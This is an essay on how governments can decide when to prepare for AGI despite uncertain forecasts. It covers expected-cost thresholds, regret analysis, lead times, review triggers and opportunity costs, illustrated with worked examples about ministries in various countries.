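That preparation costs little compared with $500 billion, but its value depends on timing. If AGI arrives in 2027, governments will have almost no time to negotiate. If forecasters push their dates back to the 2040s, governments will have plenty of time but feel little urgency. The best chance to negotiate may come after a frightening incident, when a draft that officials in Ottawa wrote years earlier could save months.

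## Choosing policies when the date is uncertain

A government can start drafting a treaty on AGI without settling when AGI will arrive, and many other decisions also need only a rough probability. Officials have to know whether the chance of an early arrival is high enough to justify preparing, given what preparing would cost and what it would prevent.

Weather forecasters have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s. The standard rule, given in *GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, is to take a precaution whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies this rule to a 10% chance of rain, where people should protect themselves only if doing so costs less than a tenth of what the rain would cost them. Two builders with different costs or potential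 losses can therefore be right to make opposite decisions from the same forecast.

### The decision rule

Suppose a health ministry can buy backup systems that would keep its hospitals running through a large AI-assisted cyberattack. It can start now or decide again in three years. Let *C* be the extra cost of starting now instead of later, such as interest and equipment that ages sooner. Let *D* be the damage that starting now would avoid, and *p* the chance that AI capable of the attack arrives before systems bought later would be ready.

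If the ministry starts now, it pays *C* for certain. If it waits, it loses *D* with probability *p*, an average loss of *p* × *D*. Starting now is cheaper when

*p* × *D* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *D*

With *C* = €1 million and *D* = €10 million, the threshold is 10%. At a 15% chance, waiting costs €1.5 million on average, so the ministry should start. At 5%, waiting costs €0.5 million, so it should hold off. The ministry doesn't have to settle whether the true figure is 15% or 60%, because it should start in either case.

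*D* covers only the damage the measure prevents. If an attack would cost €50 million and the backups would prevent a fifth of that, *D* is €10 million.

*C* is also easy to get wrong. Suppose the chance of the attack rises by five percentage points a year. Each year, the ministry compares that year's risk (5% of €10 million, or €0.5 million) with the €1 million it would save by waiting three years, and postpones. It could do this for a decade and run a 50% risk. But postponing for one year saves only about €0.33 million, which is less than that year's €0.5 million risk, so the ministry should have started in the first year.

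### Lead time and warning time

Starting early makes no difference if the capability arrives before even early preparations would be finished. Strictly, then, *p* is the chance that it arrives between the date the preparations would be finished with an early start and the date they would be finished with a late one.

This matters most for slow projects. If a power station takes ten years to build, approving it in January 2027 instead of January 2029 means it opens in 2037 instead of 2039. The earlier approval helps only if AGI arrives in those two years. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 4% chance of that. Metaculus users probably put it between 5% and 8%, if their forecasts are still as spread out as they were in early 2025. The Metaculus median is 2030, while the LEAP experts' is 2050 even assuming AGI arrives this century. Yet at a 10% threshold, both forecasts favour waiting two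 years if AGI is the only reason to build.

Warning time can matter more than the date. A country that will get a year's notice can safely wait for it if its backups take six months to install, but not if they take three years. Usually nobody knows how much notice there will be. In the ministry's case, if the chance of an attack is 15% and the chance of sufficient notice is 50%, the chance of being caught unprepared is 7.5%, so the ministry should wait. If the chance of sufficient notice is only 20%, the chance of being caught unprepared rises to 12%, so it should start installing backups.

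Countries without frontier companies should assume they will get little notice. With Claude Mythos Preview, they had about two months before a similar model went on general sale, and Anthropic warns that it might itself be late to recognise a sharp acceleration.

A government can also shorten a project's lead time. Choosing a site, drafting an emergency law or agreeing prices with suppliers in advance costs little and can cut a three-year project to one year, which makes it safer to postpone.

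### When forecasters' disagreement matters

A two-year project started in January 2027 would be finished three years earlier than one started in January 2030, so the relevant period is 2029 through 2031. Based on LEAP's figures, the chance of AGI in those three years is roughly 4%. Based on Metaculus' figures, it is about 15% to 20%. These estimates are approximate and use different definitions of AGI, but they are good enough to show when the disagreement matters.

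| Extra cost of starting now, as a share of damage avoided | LEAP experts (about 4%) | Metaculus users (15% to 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Start now | Start now |
| 10% | Wait | Start now |
| 30% | Wait | Wait |

Which forecaster is right matters only in the middle row. A finance ministry should therefore work out its threshold before it pays for better forecasts, because more precision won't change the decision if every credible forecast is on the same side of the threshold.

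### Expected cost and worst regret

Some governments prefer not to give probabilities, and Britain gave none in its AI scenarios for 2030. They can still compare policies by *regret*, which is how much more a policy costs in a given future than the best available policy would have. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) studies the rule of choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Britain used this rule to decide how much electricity capacity to buy several years ahead.

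The table compares three imaginary policies. Its invented figures combine spending and damage, minus any gains, in billions of euros.

| Policy | AGI early | AGI late | No AGI | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Prepare in stages | 55 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Build everything now | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

If AGI comes early, doing nothing leads to a loss of 100 and the best policy leads to a loss of 30, so the regret from doing nothing is 70. Preparing in stages has the lowest maximum regret, 25.

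Choosing by expected cost can give a different answer.

| Chance of early, late and no AGI | Do nothing yet | Prepare in stages | Build everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15%, 80% | **9.5** | 13 | 47.5 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 35 | **21.5** | 41 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 76 | 42.5 | **34** |

The regret rule picks the staged policy in every row because it ignores the probabilities. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) criticises the rule for this and calls the evidence for using it weak. Zachary also shows that, under common conditions, two extreme scenarios determine the result and the others hardly matter. The officials who write the most frightening and most reassuring scenarios may therefore decide the policy without meaning to.

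Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the answer, a problem that expected cost doesn't have. Suppose a consultant proposes a crash programme that would cost nothing on balance if AGI came early, but 60 otherwise. The best result for early AGI is now zero, so the staged policy's worst regret rises to 55, while building everything now still has a worst regret of 50. The crash programme has the largest worst regret, 60, yet adding it changes the rule's choice from staged preparation to building everything now.

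The scenarios are more useful for finding out how far the probabilities can move before the decision changes. If late AGI and no AGI are equally likely, staged preparation has the lowest expected cost for any chance of early AGI up to about 57%, so a cabinet can agree on it even if one minister thinks the chance is 5% and another thinks it is 50%. A *robust measure* is a policy that is worth its cost whether AGI comes early, late or not at all.

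### RAND's advice and who it was for

In their 2026 RAND study, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around. Defence planners do this when they prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also recommend asking conditional questions, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a policy would change that chance. A Chilean ministry could ask forecasters how likely its hospitals are to lose access to their AI model in 2028 if they have one supplier, and how likely if they have two. The difference between the answers would help the ministry decide whether to pay for the second supplier.

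Sarma and colleagues match the timing of each policy to a different kind of evidence:

- Security policy should follow demonstrated capability, even before anyone sells the system, and should assume the earlier plausible dates.
- Support for research, skills and infrastructure should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
- Labour policy can follow observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity, but governments have to build the machinery for it years earlier.

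The advice on labour avoids both paying for mass retraining now and waiting for redundancies before drafting an unemployment insurance law. Mass retraining may prepare people for jobs that AI will soon do, or retrain workers whose jobs were never at risk. A government that waits may need years to set up the insurance after people have started losing their jobs.

Sarma and colleagues wrote mainly for American officials, and one of their aims is to preserve the American lead. Their security advice assumes that a government can test frontier models before release. Uruguay has no frontier AI company on its territory that it could order to cooperate, and it can't build the necessary institutions on the American scale. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for the American testing body, for which they had earlier proposed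 a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per employee, so even a team of ten would cost $4.6 million a year at the same rate.

Their criteria for low-regret policies are still useful. One is that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that a meeting of about 80 specialists produced similar "no-regrets" advice, including independent testing, contingency plans and information-sharing with AI companies. But a measure that is cheap for the United States may displace something more valuable in a small country. Uruguay could hire three or four people to read other countries' test results, check released models in Spanish and advise ministries, and let larger partners test unreleased models.

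### Planning for a broad range

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are very uncertain. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own median date for it is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

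Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to plan around whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clearer, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but crude emergency measures.

Ord's range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from three to a hundred years, but planners can use his estimate of about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. That chance justifies many cheap precautions, while slow projects remain worthwhile. A project that would deliver its benefits in five years, and would be worthless after transformative AI, keeps about 80% of its expected value. If it was much better than the alternatives before accounting for this risk, it probably still is.

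The discount depends on the project. Zambia would still need electrical engineers after AGI, at least until robots could repair power lines, so a five-year course to train them loses less than a fifth of its value. A course for translators could lose much more, since AI may replace much of their work well before it becomes transformative.

Ord adds that if AGI arrives later, the world will have changed more by then. By 2035, today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, or China may be ahead in chips. Even a government that is confident AGI is far away therefore has a reason to avoid fifteen-year contracts with one supplier.

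### Seven decisions, from quick to slow

Decisions differ most in how long they take and how easily a government can reverse them. The lead times in the table are rough estimates and will vary between countries.

| Decision | Lead time | If the forecast is wrong | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access contracts | Months | Easy to change if the terms are short | Sign with two suppliers and require notice of withdrawal |
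| Cyber defence | Months to three years | Still useful against ordinary attacks | Start now, using the earliest credible dates |
| Testing staff | One to two years | Staff can move to other technical work | Hire a small team or share one |
| Data centres | Two to four years | Chips lose value quickly | Secure the site and power connection, and buy chips in stages |
| Social insurance | Three to six years | Payments are hard to withdraw, but records and payment systems stay useful | Build the machinery and expand payments when jobs disappear |
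| Power supply | Four to twelve years | Hard to reverse, but electricity has other buyers | Build for demand that exists without AGI |
| Curricula | Five to fifteen years | A generation may lack a skill it needs | Keep basic skills broad and review vocational courses often |

Cyber defence has the best case for starting immediately, because the threat already exists and the benefits don't depend on AGI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that dealing with the threats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model will help societies prepare for later generations of AI. It recommends sharing incident reports, as competing aircraft manufacturers do with accident data. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. For example, a shared team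 could warn Estonian hospitals about an attack that had reached Finland the day before.

Data centres are easier to build in stages than they look. Suppose a €1 billion project consists of €100 million for land and grid connections, €300 million for buildings and €600 million for chips. A government can spend the first €100 million now and most of the rest when it has customers. If demand never comes, it can sell a site with a good power connection, whereas buying the chips at the start would also have left it with hundreds of millions of euros' worth of ageing equipment.

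A government can build the system for delivering social insurance before it commits to larger payments. The system needs records of who works where, a way to pay people quickly, and a law that allows larger payments in an emergency. It would also help after a flood or a factory closure. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants had to handle severe economic disruption from AI, and collects the capabilities and playbooks they thought governments would need beforehand. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven economic policies, partly by how well each would work in different scenarios. That is a good test, but both economists work for Google DeepMind, so a finance ministry should check their ranking against its own needs.

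School curricula are slow to change, so they shouldn't follow a single forecast. A school that dropped programming in 2027 because AI writes code would leave its pupils worse off if employers in 2035 still wanted people who could check that code. Short adult courses carry much less risk because a college can change them every year.

### Review triggers

A *review trigger* is an observable event, named in advance, that makes a government reconsider a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A small state can watch for similar events without access to any laboratory. The table lists proposed triggers, with thresholds that each country should adjust.

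| Event | Where to look | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| The 50% time horizon passes one working month | METR | Cyber defence and software exports |
| Open-weight models come within three months of closed ones at hacking | Epoch AI | Deadlines for installing security updates |
| Agents match professionals on 70% of freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | Support for workers in outsourced services |
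| Two frontier companies report that AI leads half of their research | Company publications | Every plan that assumes AGI after 2035 |
| A new model is still unavailable locally six months after its American release | Suppliers' terms | Access contracts |
| Vacancies in exposed jobs fall 15% more than other vacancies within a year | National labour statistics | Unemployment payments and retraining |
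| The time horizon takes more than 18 months to double | METR | Data centres and power stations planned for AI |

The last trigger would slow a plan down. If every trigger calls for more spending, the plan will never prompt a government to check whether it has prepared too much.

A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for the plan it starts. Suppose a ministry needs three years to prepare for AI that can complete a software task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double nine times in three years, so the ministry should start when the horizon reaches about four hours, which happened long ago. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the ministry should start at about 57 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September 2026, so at that rate the horizon would reach 57 hours around the end of the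 year. At either rate, waiting for a spectacular demonstration would be a mistake for a plan this slow.

Single measurements also produce false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators has a 20% chance of a false alarm in a given year. If the alarms are unrelated, there is a 49% chance of at least one, but only a 10% chance of two or more. Requiring two alarms before starting a review would therefore avoid most needless reviews, though it would help less if the same leaked test answers affected several indicators. For cyber defence, one convincing demonstration of a new attack should be enough to start a review.

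Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic responses to AI milestones. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, including professional exams, but no single one changed policy dramatically, partly because people argue about what each result means. A government can instead commit to a review when a trigger is met. For example, a law could require a named minister to publish a decision within 60 days of a trigger, including the reasons if the decision is to do nothing.

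### How much weight to give each forecast

Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends, investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, and specific AGI dates and economic forecasts as weak ones. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. They also find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI expertise relative to forecasting skill.

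Any numerical weights are therefore a matter of judgement. A ministry that wants to combine probabilities for the same event could start with the weights below. They differ by question because a source that is good at predicting next year's AI may have no special insight into AGI.

| Kind of forecast | AI in the next two years | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trends in capability | 40% | 10% |
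| Forecasters with good one-year records | 25% | 5% |
| Company leaders | 15% | 5% |
| Forecasting platforms | 10% | 25% |
| Expert surveys and panels | 5% | 35% |
| Models of AI progress | 5% | 20% |
| Investment and market prices | 0% | 0% |

Measured trends get the most weight for the near future because they record what AI has already done. Expert panels get little weight for the near future because they have predicted test scores poorly, but they get more for AGI because they draw on the widest range of expertise. Leaders get more weight for the next two years, when their inside knowledge is most useful. Investment gets no weight because it doesn't imply a particular date, although a sharp fall would be a reason to update the other forecasts.

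The exact weights given to different forecasts often don't matter. Suppose a panel gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and a platform gives it 75%. Giving the panel 70% of the weight produces a combined chance of 36.5%, and giving it 30% produces 58.5%. A ministry whose threshold for acting is 10% should act in both cases. If its threshold is 50%, the decision depends on the weights, and the ministry would do better to look for a cheaper or more reversible version of the project.

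### Can a small chance justify any spending?

A weakness of the rule *p* × *D* > *C* is that even a tiny probability seems to justify any cost if *D* is large enough. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people could defend every extra safety measure this way, and that the costs of excessive caution are hard to see. For example, nobody can count the companies that were never started because of a badly designed rule.

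*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates for a catastrophe involving AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly. A country that valued its own losses at $1 trillion would have an expected loss of $800 million in the slow case and $10 billion in the rapid one.

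*D* counts only the damage that the country's own spending would prevent, so this doesn't necessarily mean the country should spend $10 billion. If a national testing team reduced the 1% risk by one part in ten thousand, that reduction would be worth $1 million. The country might do more good by paying for part of an international team, or by making its food and water supplies more resilient to any disaster.

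Very small probabilities are also too unreliable to multiply by very large losses. For a loss of $1 trillion, the Forecasting Research Institute's two median estimates of the probability of human extinction, 5% and one in 15 million, would give expected losses of $50 billion and about $67,000. A parliament would do better to set a fixed budget for all catastrophic risks, then ask which measures would reduce them most.

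### Is waiting for evidence too late?

The opposite objection is that a government that waits for evidence will act too late, and this is often true of dangerous capabilities. RAND likewise concludes from its research on AGI planning that governments have to develop the tools they need in a crisis long before it begins.

But the objection applies to some parts of a policy more than others. Portugal can pass an emergency unemployment law now and wait for evidence before paying anyone under it. It can also plan how to ration computing power without buying a data centre. Waiting is dangerous when preparation takes longer than the warning will last, but so is acting early if a mistake would be hard to undo. Where both dangers exist, as with training doctors, a country can keep training people for the current system while it tests AI alongside them.

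Sarma and colleagues accept that, even with this approach, many preparations wouldn't be ready if AGI arrived in 2028. They recommend starting with the quickest ones. Offline backups, a list of essential services and an agreement with a second AI supplier could be ready within a year.

### When money has better uses

The basic rule compares preparing for AGI with saving the money. A low-income country usually has urgent uses for it, such as vaccines, roads and teachers' salaries. If the best alternative produces benefits worth *k* for every dollar spent, the rule becomes

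*p* × *D* > *k* × *C*

With *C* = 1 and *D* = 10, the threshold is 10% when *k* is 1. If the money could instead fund a vaccination programme that returns $5 of benefits per dollar, *k* is 5 and the threshold rises to 50%. Malawi could therefore be right to turn down a project that Norway should start at once, even if both governments believe the same forecast and face the same damage.

Ten testing staff at American rates would cost $4.6 million a year, enough for about 900,000 pupils to use Ghana's text-message mathematics tutor at its lowest reported cost of $5 each. Local salaries would be far lower, but a country with few AI specialists would be taking them from its universities and telephone companies. It can instead use tests published elsewhere and share a small team with its neighbours.

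Electricity, internet access and digital payments meet the stricter rule much more easily, because most of their benefits don't depend on AGI. Basic cyber defence often meets it too. A hospital in Lilongwe that keeps offline copies of its patient records is safer from today's criminals as well as from more capable AI.

Low-income countries also have more time for some decisions. If AI changes office work in Europe years before it does in Malawi, the Malawian labour ministry can see which European jobs disappeared and which retraining programmes failed before it spends much on its own programmes. Malawi doesn't have that advantage in cyber defence, or in jobs that serve foreign clients.
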